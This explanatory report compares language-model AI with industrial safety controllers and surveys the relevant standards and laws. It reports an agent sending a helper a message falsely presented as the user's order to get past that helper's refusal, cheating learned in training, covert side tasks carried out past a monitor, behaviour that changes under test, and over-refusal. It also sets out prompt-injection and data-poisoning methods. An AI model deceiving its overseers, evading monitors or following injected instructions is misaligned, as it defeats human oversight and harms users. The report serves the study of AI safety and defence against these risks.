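An embedded controller, such as the computer that operates the valve in the chemical plant, follows a program written for a defined job. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of text, and users can ask it to do almost anything. Both can fail by accident or under attack, but with a language model it is often harder to tell which has happened, and a good test result is a weaker guide to what an attacker could do. Many models now work as agents that read email, change software or operate a computer on a user's behalf, so a failure can do more than produce a wrong answer.

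### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

The shutdown system in the valve example has a one-sentence specification: close the feed line when the pressure passes the limit. If the line stays open, the system has failed, and engineers can look for the part or code responsible. Developers tend to use machine learning for jobs that nobody can specify this way. A technical report on AI and functional safety by IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, lists the lack of an advance specification as one problem in verifying AI systems. Another is that one behaviour can't be separated from the rest, so retraining a model to correct one kind of answer may change others.

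Some AI companies publish a description of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that such a document describes intended behaviour, not what the deployed model does, and that outsiders don't know which version OpenAI used to train a given model.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using scenarios in which two values conflict and on which leading models disagreed most. Cases in which all five models frequently broke the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in these scenarios as elsewhere. Often the specification itself was at fault, because two of its principles called for opposite answers. Three leading models that judged whether answers complied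 agreed only moderately, whereas two assessors of the shutdown system could both read the pressure gauge.

A learned flaw is still a systematic failure, since every copy of the model has it, but engineers can't guard against it in the usual way. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby explain that critical industries typically want less than one failure in a billion demands. No feasible amount of testing can establish that, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning at present. They would rather put simpler, well-understood safeguards around a model than depend on the model itself to work correctly.

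### Text that acts as a command

A pressure sensor sends a controller a number. An attacker can forge the number to provoke the wrong response, but can't use it to rewrite the controller's rules. Ordinary software sometimes treats data as commands by mistake, but programmers can fix this by keeping the two separate.

Language models do not separate instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, which may include text from the developer, the user and a stranger's web page. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection, which means planting an instruction in material the model will read. In one of David C's examples, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for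 interview.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack agents in this way. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in some software, and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal this. For instance, an assistant might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

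About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and every model sometimes failed. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced both. Participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers rarely have. However, they had only one turn to persuade the agent, and the rates average attempts by beginners with attempts by a few highly skilled people.

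The same weakness can cause an accident. Suppose a manager forwards an email that ends "please delete the old files", a request meant for a colleague, and the manager's AI assistant deletes them. Nobody attacked the system, but an attacker would use the same mechanism. A safety team and a security team would both have reason to record the incident, and neither could remove its cause by looking for a worn part or a stolen password.

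### Users who mean harm

Johnson and Kelly described safety engineers as assuming a benevolent operator, and much of a plant's security exists to keep everyone else away from the controls. A general-purpose model has millions of operators, some of whom log in with their own accounts and want help harming other people. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, so it has to infer the user's intent from the wording.

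Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports how the model handled harmful requests in tests before its release. In one test, the model worked as a coding agent and received 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate or borderline ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, ten times each. It refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. On a separate set of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, it refused about 86%. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so harmful requests should succeed less often in those products.

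AI models that refuse more malicious requests tend to refuse more legitimate ones too. An older model, Claude Opus 5, helped with 99.7% of the legitimate security requests but refused only 83.6% of the malicious ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a stronger version of this pattern. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work and refused malicious requests least often. Designers of control rooms face a similar choice when they decide whether to lock out an operator who mistypes a password. But they can check who the operator is, whereas an AI developer who verifies a user's identity still learns little about what the user plans to do.

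### Faults planted in training data

A saboteur normally needs access to a controller's program or hardware to plant a fault in it, whereas much of a language model's training text comes from the public internet, where anyone can add to it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave when given particular prompts. Larger models did not require more documents. The experiment used models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and the fault only made them produce gibberish, so it is less clear how easily someone could plant a more harmful fault in a frontier model.

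Checking a sample of the data would probably not help. Suppose a developer trains on a billion documents, 250 of them malicious, and reviewers examine a million chosen at random. Even if they recognise every malicious document they see, the chance that they see at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{10^9}\right)^{10^6} \approx 0.22$$

or 22%. Testing the finished model is unlikely to reveal the fault either, unless a tester happens to use the trigger. A dishonest programmer could hide a secret command in a controller in much the same way, but there a reviewer can read the source code.

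A fault planted in an AI model may also spread further than one planted in a controller. An error in a controller's unit conversion doesn't make its clock run slow. Bengio and colleagues' supplement describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers had trained them further to write insecure code.

### Copies that fail together

Redundant processors, like those at the Saudi refinery, protect well against hardware faults. Two copies of a language model are more like two processors running the same faulty program. Their answers can differ because developers usually build in some randomness, but they share the same weaknesses. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

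Engineers normally deal with shared faults by using two different designs, but two different language models may be less independent than one might hope. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several companies' models. Models also share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two of them both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. The correlation was stronger for more accurate models. One pair with no publicly known connection, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

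*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors make voting among models less reliable. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority of them would be right 99.6% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't always select it.

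A smaller exploratory study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that four models from two companies all failed 6 of 46 questions from a difficult benchmark, and it warns against treating agreement as proof of correctness. The evidence in these studies comes mainly from tests with set answers. A certifier would instead want to know how likely a second model is to miss an attack that the first has missed. This matters because developers increasingly use one model to monitor another. Anthropic, for example, monitors its agents with an earlier Claude model.

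### Refusals and fallbacks

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that comes to a halt. Like a ventilator or a heating plant in winter, an AI system can't always stop safely. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors with only half of them. Refusing to answer can also do harm if the user needs the information in an emergency. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* found many unnecessary refusals by comparing two Claude models on sensitive topics.

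Claude Fable 5.1 uses separate programs called classifiers to detect requests that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Instead of refusing a flagged request, the system has an earlier model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. This is close to what engineers call a safe state, because the earlier model is less capable and so less useful to a criminal.

Diverting requests to an older model also gave attackers a way in. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. About 9% of the attempts succeeded. The classifiers had diverted 95% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With a stronger attacker, about 57% of attempts succeeded, but again none did in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered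 itself. An extra screen for injected instructions cut the two overall success rates to about 2% and 13%. Anthropic is working on how the classifiers interact.

So a measure against malicious users made the system easier for outsiders to hijack. If two teams had each tested only their own safeguard, both safeguards could have been approved.

### Misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and it can become misaligned without being attacked. During the training of Fable 5.1, some practice tasks inadvertently rewarded guessing passwords, and the model then cheated in related ways on other tasks. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training.

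Misalignment is hard to place in either of the traditional categories. It begins like an accident, as an unwanted side effect of training. But a capable misaligned model might wait until an inspection is over to misbehave, which a corroded valve can't do. Security engineers are used to opponents who hide and choose their moment, but they expect those opponents to be outsiders, or at least people. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability and apart from malicious use, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives misalignment its own threat model.

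Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. In one case, a helper that the model had set up refused to post a software review because the user had not directly asked for it. Fable 5.1 then started a new helper with a message falsely presented as the user's order. An outside attacker might have sent a similar message. Anthropic judged that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, and found no long-term deception.

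Anthropic also tests what a model could do if it were disloyal. In one experiment, testers gave the model a software job on a real Linux computer and told it to also complete a harmful side task, such as stealing a credential, without alerting a monitor. It succeeded undetected in about 13% of attempts when it could reason at length and in about 22% when it could not. Those were the highest rates of any model Anthropic had released. Because the testers had told the model to do this, the result shows the model's ability, not its inclination. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

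#### Is a misaligned model like an insider?

There is a good case for defending against AI agents the way companies already defend against employees who abuse their access. Like an insider, an agent has legitimate credentials and information about the systems it works on, and it may be able to detect monitoring. The standard defences limit each person's access, require a second person's approval for dangerous actions and keep logs that the person can't alter. Because these defences don't depend on knowing the insider's motives, they would also help if the agent had been trained on poisoned data or had followed instructions in a malicious email.

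Employers deter insiders with wages, careers and the threat of prison, but nobody knows how to deter a model. However, developers can run a model through thousands of trials, read its reasoning and retrain it, which no employer can do with staff. The two-person rule also loses much of its value if both parties are copies of one model, or even different models that miss the same problems.

A deeper objection is that comparing a model to an insider assumes the model has intentions. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Such a program has no loyalties, so investigators who treated it as an insider might look for a motive when the fault lay in the permissions its owner had given it.

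The monitored cases from Anthropic fit neither picture perfectly, because nobody had tricked the model, yet it was trying to do what its user wanted. The insider comparison seems useful for choosing defences, where it errs on the side of caution. But it is a poor way to predict what a model will do, and it doesn't give a certifier a failure rate to use in calculations.

### What a clean test result means

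Suppose testers run 3,000 random trials on a system and see no failures. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, statisticians look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.001$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.1% per trial. This is a respectable result for a shutdown system. It is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and at that rate a system that had to act once a year would fail about once in 1,000 years.

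Someone attacking an AI model doesn't have to wait a year between attempts. If the failure rate is 0.1% and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. Automated attackers could make that many attempts in an afternoon. The true rate may be well below the upper bound, but the 3,000 trials can't establish that.

Even this calculation is too generous to the tester, because it assumes that the attacker draws attempts at random from the same pool as the trials. Real attackers choose. They drop what fails, vary what nearly works and borrow methods that succeeded elsewhere. Anthropic's results for three models show how much the attacker matters:

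| Model | Fixed set of known attacks | Automated attacker | Stronger automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 9.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 90.9% |

The figures are success rates per attempt, without the extra screen for injected instructions. The first column isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the fixed set covers more kinds of task. The last two columns use the same 40 coding scenarios. In those scenarios, the stronger attacker raised the rate for Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%, moving it from the most robust of the three models to the least. A buyer who saw only the middle column would have thought Opus 5 safer than Fable 5.1. On the fixed set, the success rate was below 0.1% whether or not requests were diverted to the older model, which made diversion look harmless.

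These attackers had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually knows the target less well and risks detection with every failed attempt, which is why Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test. A certifier would still have to decide which attacker to assume, much as the owner of an industrial plant does when choosing a target SL.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison of three defences, and no defence, on two models that anyone can download. The attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points when a fixed list of attacks was replaced with an attacker who had ten attempts at each goal. On one of the models, most of the rise remained even when the attacker never saw the model's responses, so much of the attacker's advantage there came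 from making several different attempts rather than from learning from failed ones.

Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack on an agent operating a computer screen worked 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reports. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate was 78.6%, probably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. The formula's prediction can therefore be too high or too low, and testers can't correct it without knowing how the attempts are related.

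The number of trials can mislead. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated with small changes. Agents trained on more of these attacks became easier to hijack. A failed search for attacks also proves little. *RAISED* (2026) reports testing a method for making agents resist injected instructions against an adaptive attack program. The program never received any signal it could use to improve its attacks, so the paper does not count the program's failure as evidence that the defence was robust.

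#### Tests that the model recognises

Misalignment also undermines the calculation. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can have a different failure rate in use than in tests, even if nobody attacks it. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

A small experiment by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change how often it fails. On a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but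 a 27-point difference from a single sentence would matter a great deal to a certifier.

Anthropic looks for this kind of awareness by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. In that report, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The complaint in the title is fair, because the 43% doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

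A misaligned model could also escape detection by misbehaving very rarely. One that did so once in 10,000 uses would pass 3,000 trials without a failure about 74% of the time, then misbehave about 100 times in a million uses. Anthropic tested whether its models could act at a low rate by asking them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a method for producing it, they never took the action in 4,000 samples per setting. This is mildly reassuring about current models, but it doesn't cover a model that misbehaves only in rare situations, because that model wouldn't need randomness.

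### Protections that carry over

Much of the older security work, most clearly access control, applies to AI with little change because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then be unable to send payments, however persuasive the email was. David C also advises logging the model's actions, since an attacker will often fail several times before succeeding.

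*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of protection in one system. Defences meant to keep the model from following injected instructions stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. Only ordinary software outside the model could authorise an action, and all 12 attempts to gain that power failed. This is weak evidence, because the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 22%. The stronger evidence is that the researchers could prove the boundary between the model and that software correct and check it exhaustively, which engineers can do with a small controller but not with a language model.

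Signed updates also work for AI models. As with a pump's software, a signature shows that a model file came from its developer and hasn't been altered since. It doesn't show that the training data was clean, because a developer who didn't know the data was poisoned would still sign the model.

Developers also have to protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. This requires familiar measures such as encryption, restricted access and monitoring of large transfers. Anthropic lists weight security beside sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment. The stakes are higher than with most controller software because someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the developer's classifiers or monitors and could train it to stop refusing requests. Unlike a hospital that can replace a stolen password, the developer has no way to recall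 stolen weights.

A physical limit such as the infusion pump's mechanical ceiling would work just as well against an injected instruction or a misaligned model. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards of this kind, but they acknowledge that many systems need AI even to perceive what the guard should check. A self-driving car, for example, needs AI to detect other vehicles. For an agent that writes software or answers questions, it is often unclear what a simple guard would measure.

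## What do present rules and standards ask of AI systems?

Functional safety standards deal with AI mainly by limiting how directly it can be involved in a safety function. Newer AI laws cover general-purpose models themselves, but they mostly require developers to assess their own models and publish or report the results. An outside body can refuse to approve AI for sale in medical devices and some other regulated products, but it has no such power over a frontier model on its own.

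### Six ways to use AI around a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, the technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, includes an example classification with two scales. One scale, the usage level, describes how a system uses AI, and the other describes how well engineers can assure the AI technology. The table applies the usage levels to invented examples from the plant with the valve.

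| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It belongs to the safety system and can make the system's decisions | A neural network decides when to close the feed line |
| A2 | It belongs to the safety system but can't make the decisions | A network warns that the shut-off valve is about to seize |
| B1 | Engineers use it only during development, for a function that can make decisions | An AI tool writes the shutdown logic |
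| B2 | Engineers use it only during development, for a function that can't make decisions | An AI tool writes the software that displays the valve's test results |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An AI system runs the ordinary pressure controller |
| D | It is outside the safety function, and segregation keeps it from having any effect | A chatbot drafts shift reports on an isolated computer |

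Level C is easy to underestimate. In the original example, the controller let the pressure run away once in ten years, and the shutdown system failed on one demand in 2,000, so the vessel burst about once in 20,000 years. Suppose an AI controller lets the pressure run away once a year. The yearly frequency of a burst becomes

$$1 \times 0.0005 = 0.0005$$

or one burst in 2,000 years, although the shutdown system is exactly as reliable as before. To get back to one in 20,000 years, the owner would need a shutdown system that failed no more than once in 20,000 demands, which means moving from SIL 3 to SIL 4.

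### Three classes of technology

The other scale has three classes. AI technology belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. It belongs to Class II if those standards aren't enough but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. It belongs to Class III if existing standards don't cover it and engineers can't identify adequate additional methods.

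One product can contain elements from different classes. The libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary software, so they can be in Class I. The trained model that runs on them is more likely to be in Class II or III, according to the report.

TR 5469 states that, when it was published, there were no known methods suitable for sufficiently reducing the risk of Class III technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, a plant can use AI of any class, because ordinary risk reduction doesn't depend on the AI. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during operation.

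TR 5469 is only a technical report, so this verdict isn't a ban. Some functional safety standards do forbid AI, according to the report. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, discusses AI mainly as a way to correct faults automatically, and its software part recommends against this use for SIL 2 and above.

A claim that an AI system is at level D is partly a security claim. TR 5469 gives the example of separating the AI with a sandbox or a hypervisor, which is software that keeps programs on the same machine apart. A safety engineer might check that a crash in the chatbot can't slow the shutdown logic. But the separation must also withstand an intruder who takes over the chatbot, and an agent that looks for ways around restrictions, as Claude Fable 5.1 occasionally did. The attackers at the Saudi refinery reached its safety network, which the owners presumably thought was separate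 enough.

### Attacks on the model

TR 5469 divides malicious inputs into two kinds. Some break the software that runs the model, for instance by containing more data than a program has room for. TR 5469 refers readers to ordinary security standards, including ISA/IEC 62443, for these inputs. Others leave the software working properly but lead the model to a wrong answer. For example, an attacker might put a few stickers on an object so that a camera system misidentifies it. Because this attack works through the camera, it can succeed even if the system has no network connection. TR 5469 says existing standards are not sufficient against this second kind of input.

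The report mainly advises keeping the equipment safe even if an attack succeeds. A separate supervision function can take over when it detects a problem, much as the infusion pump's mechanical ceiling limits the dose. Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks or try to filter out the manipulation, but the report cites cases where two such filters failed.

The report links safety and security analysis by telling analysts to work out how an attack would affect functional safety before they choose countermeasures. It does not cover how to control the attacker. It also warns that properties that help a model resist attacks can conflict with those required for functional safety, and leaves such conflicts to a broader assessment of the system.

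TR 5469 says that leaving out protection may be appropriate if an attack could hurt only the attackers themselves. That could be reasonable for a machine with a single operator, but it would be dangerous for a chatbot, because people who trick a general-purpose model into helping with a crime usually intend to harm someone else.

The report also discusses a fault that resembles misalignment. A camera system rewarded for detecting people might learn to follow them and so miss events elsewhere. One suggested remedy is an independent system that checks whether the AI has earned its reward.

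### Where would a frontier model fall?

TR 5469 does not assign frontier models to a class, but it is a fairly strong inference that they belong in Class III for most safety functions. Developers can't fully specify a frontier model's behaviour, correct one part of it without risking changes elsewhere, or put a reliable limit on how often an attacker will succeed. Class II methods would have to fill gaps of this kind.

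The inference is weaker for narrow tasks, because the class depends partly on the application. Suppose a plant uses a fixed version of a language model only to sort maintenance reports into urgent and routine, and engineers test it on thousands of past reports. The engineers might be able to define the properties they need and argue for Class II. That argument would be much harder to make if the same model had to decide when to close the feed line. Good test results wouldn't be enough, because an attacker would choose the inputs.

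*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation before risky ones, and whether people can interrupt it. The paper presents these measurements as possible evidence for a functional safety analysis, but does not offer its framework as a safety standard.

Settling the class would still answer only part of the question about frontier AI, because the classification concerns equipment that has a safety function. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a weapon, there may be no such equipment and no defined safe state, in which case the usage levels don't apply.

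### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC's 2025 drafts of the third edition turn these classes into "software technology classes", but two parts of the standard are inconsistent about Class III. In the draft of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, the standard applies to Class I software and, with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. Class III appears only in a note, according to which the idea of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class.

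That note could mislead a buyer. A manufacturer might truthfully say that a product's processor meets SIL 2 while the processor runs a Class III model. The buyer would learn from the SIL how rarely the processor fails, but not how often the model gives a dangerous answer.

IEC's draft of Part 3, on software, lists Class III software as within its scope, along with Classes I and II. But its foreword limits all requirements on AI to references to outside guidance, so the draft gives manufacturers no method for making Class III software safe. Part 1 probably prevails, because engineers are supposed to use Part 3 only together with Part 1. If so, a manufacturer could not use the standard to support a safety integrity level (SIL) claim for a safety function that relied on Class III software.

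The final IEC text, which could resolve the disagreement, is expected in early 2027. In its summary of the final Part 1, IEC mentions a clarification about AI but does not say how the standard treats each class. In its summary of the final Part 3, IEC does not list AI among the changes. It mentions new guidance on "data driven systems", but the 2025 draft's headings on that subject concern software that users configure with parameters, not machine learning.

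The treatment of Class II depends on TS 22440, which is also unfinished. According to BSI, a joint working group of specialists in AI and functional safety is writing it. The reason given in the original proposal was that existing general standards don't comprehensively address safety-critical AI, which makes the technology hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain requirements, and *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says that engineers should use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 3 will give worked examples. Serbia's standards institute lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

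If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will accept Class II software only with requirements that are not yet final. Manufacturers could work from the draft requirements, but a certifier might hesitate to approve a product on that basis.

TS 22440 includes only general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Together, these documents call for linked analyses of safety and security. Independent assessors can refuse a certificate, but refusal keeps a product off the market only if a law, regulator or customer requires the certificate.

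### One article on faults and attacks

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both safety and security in Article 15, which applies to high-risk AI systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggested measures include backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, through attacks such as poisoning training data or designing inputs to make a model err. For example, an AI system that regulates pressure in a gas network would need to cope with both a broken sensor and a forged reading.

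The two requirements can still lead to separate analyses. If a manufacturer shows that its product meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, it can generally count this as compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. Nobody has to show how a successful attack would change the results of the fault analysis. Article 9, which requires a risk management system, would be the natural place to link the two analyses, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

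The AI Act uses the distinction between safety and security to decide which systems count as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, but the Act's introductory text says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An AI system that monitors water pressure is therefore high-risk, while one that monitors the same plant's network for intruders may not be, even though intruders could interfere with the pressure.

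Providers of AI for critical infrastructure normally check their own compliance. If a medical device containing AI already needs a notified body's certificate, that body also examines the AI requirements and can refuse the certificate. Market surveillance authorities can later act against either kind of system.

Most rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 is a good example of a joint legal requirement, but regulators have no experience of enforcing it yet.

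### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

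$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of pieces of text, roughly word fragments, in its training data. A hypothetical model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion fragments, would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would pass the EU threshold but fall short of the 10²⁶ that California uses. Neither threshold measures how dangerous a model is, and better training methods can make a smaller model equally capable.

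A single article gives developers of models in this group both safety and security duties. They must evaluate their models, including with adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

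The chapter links safety and security more firmly than Article 55 does. Companies have to write one framework for both and submit a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. Safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, must hold up against people who try to get around them. Security measures must protect the weights against outsiders and insiders, and the code's insider threats include a model that copies itself out of the company or sabotages its work. The security commitments therefore cover misaligned models, as does the assessment of loss of control.

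The company must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it goes ahead. This resembles the single decision the FDA makes for a pump, except that the developer sets the criteria and applies them to its own product. The code generally calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The evaluators provide evidence but can't veto a release.

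The Commission doesn't approve models in advance either. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, evaluating a model, and fining the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After release, it can restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal if necessary, but no authority can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

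### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased model weights. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

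The law doesn't specify whether the company should analyse these subjects together, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes both safety and security events. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, provided it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The false order that Fable 5.1 sent to its helper would probably not meet that condition.

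This definition leaves a security gap. A developer whose model weights are stolen need not report the theft as a critical incident until someone is hurt, even though the thief can remove the model's safeguards. A safety engineer would call the theft a near miss and want to investigate it immediately.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must follow their published frameworks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But they don't need permission to release a model, and a developer whose framework sets weak limits can comply with the law by observing them.

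New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but shortens the normal reporting time to 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor dropped this ban, so New York will also have no power to refuse a release.

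### AI in medical devices

The FDA can refuse an AI-enabled medical device on safety or security grounds, as it can any other medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on these devices adds advice about the model, including its training data, its performance for different groups of patients, and how the manufacturer will monitor it after sale.

According to the draft's section on cybersecurity, an attack can cause several familiar faults that also arise by accident. A model's performance can drift because a hospital buys new scanners or because an attacker changes the model's input data. Bias may come from an unrepresentative set of patients or from tampering with the training data. A manufacturer that asked only its statisticians or only its security team about drift might miss a cause outside that team's expertise.

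The FDA also has a partial solution to the conflict between patches and approvals. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the device, how the company will test them and what effect they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that detects fractures could plan to retrain it on images from more scanners and release the new version only if it missed no more fractures than the old one. The plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the company couldn't use the plan to add tumour diagnosis.

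A frontier developer would find such a plan hard to write, because a new model may gain abilities that nobody intended. In any case, the FDA's authority depends on what a product is for. A general-purpose chatbot does not become a medical device just because people ask it about their symptoms. If a company sells the same model as software for diagnosing disease, it will usually need authorisation, and the FDA will review the product for that use and not everything else the model can do.

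### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

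Trump's AI task force has given six technology companies until 31 December 2026 to each form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set January dates for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

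The companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. Until then, auditors may have to rely on each company's own criteria, which would make their findings hard to compare.

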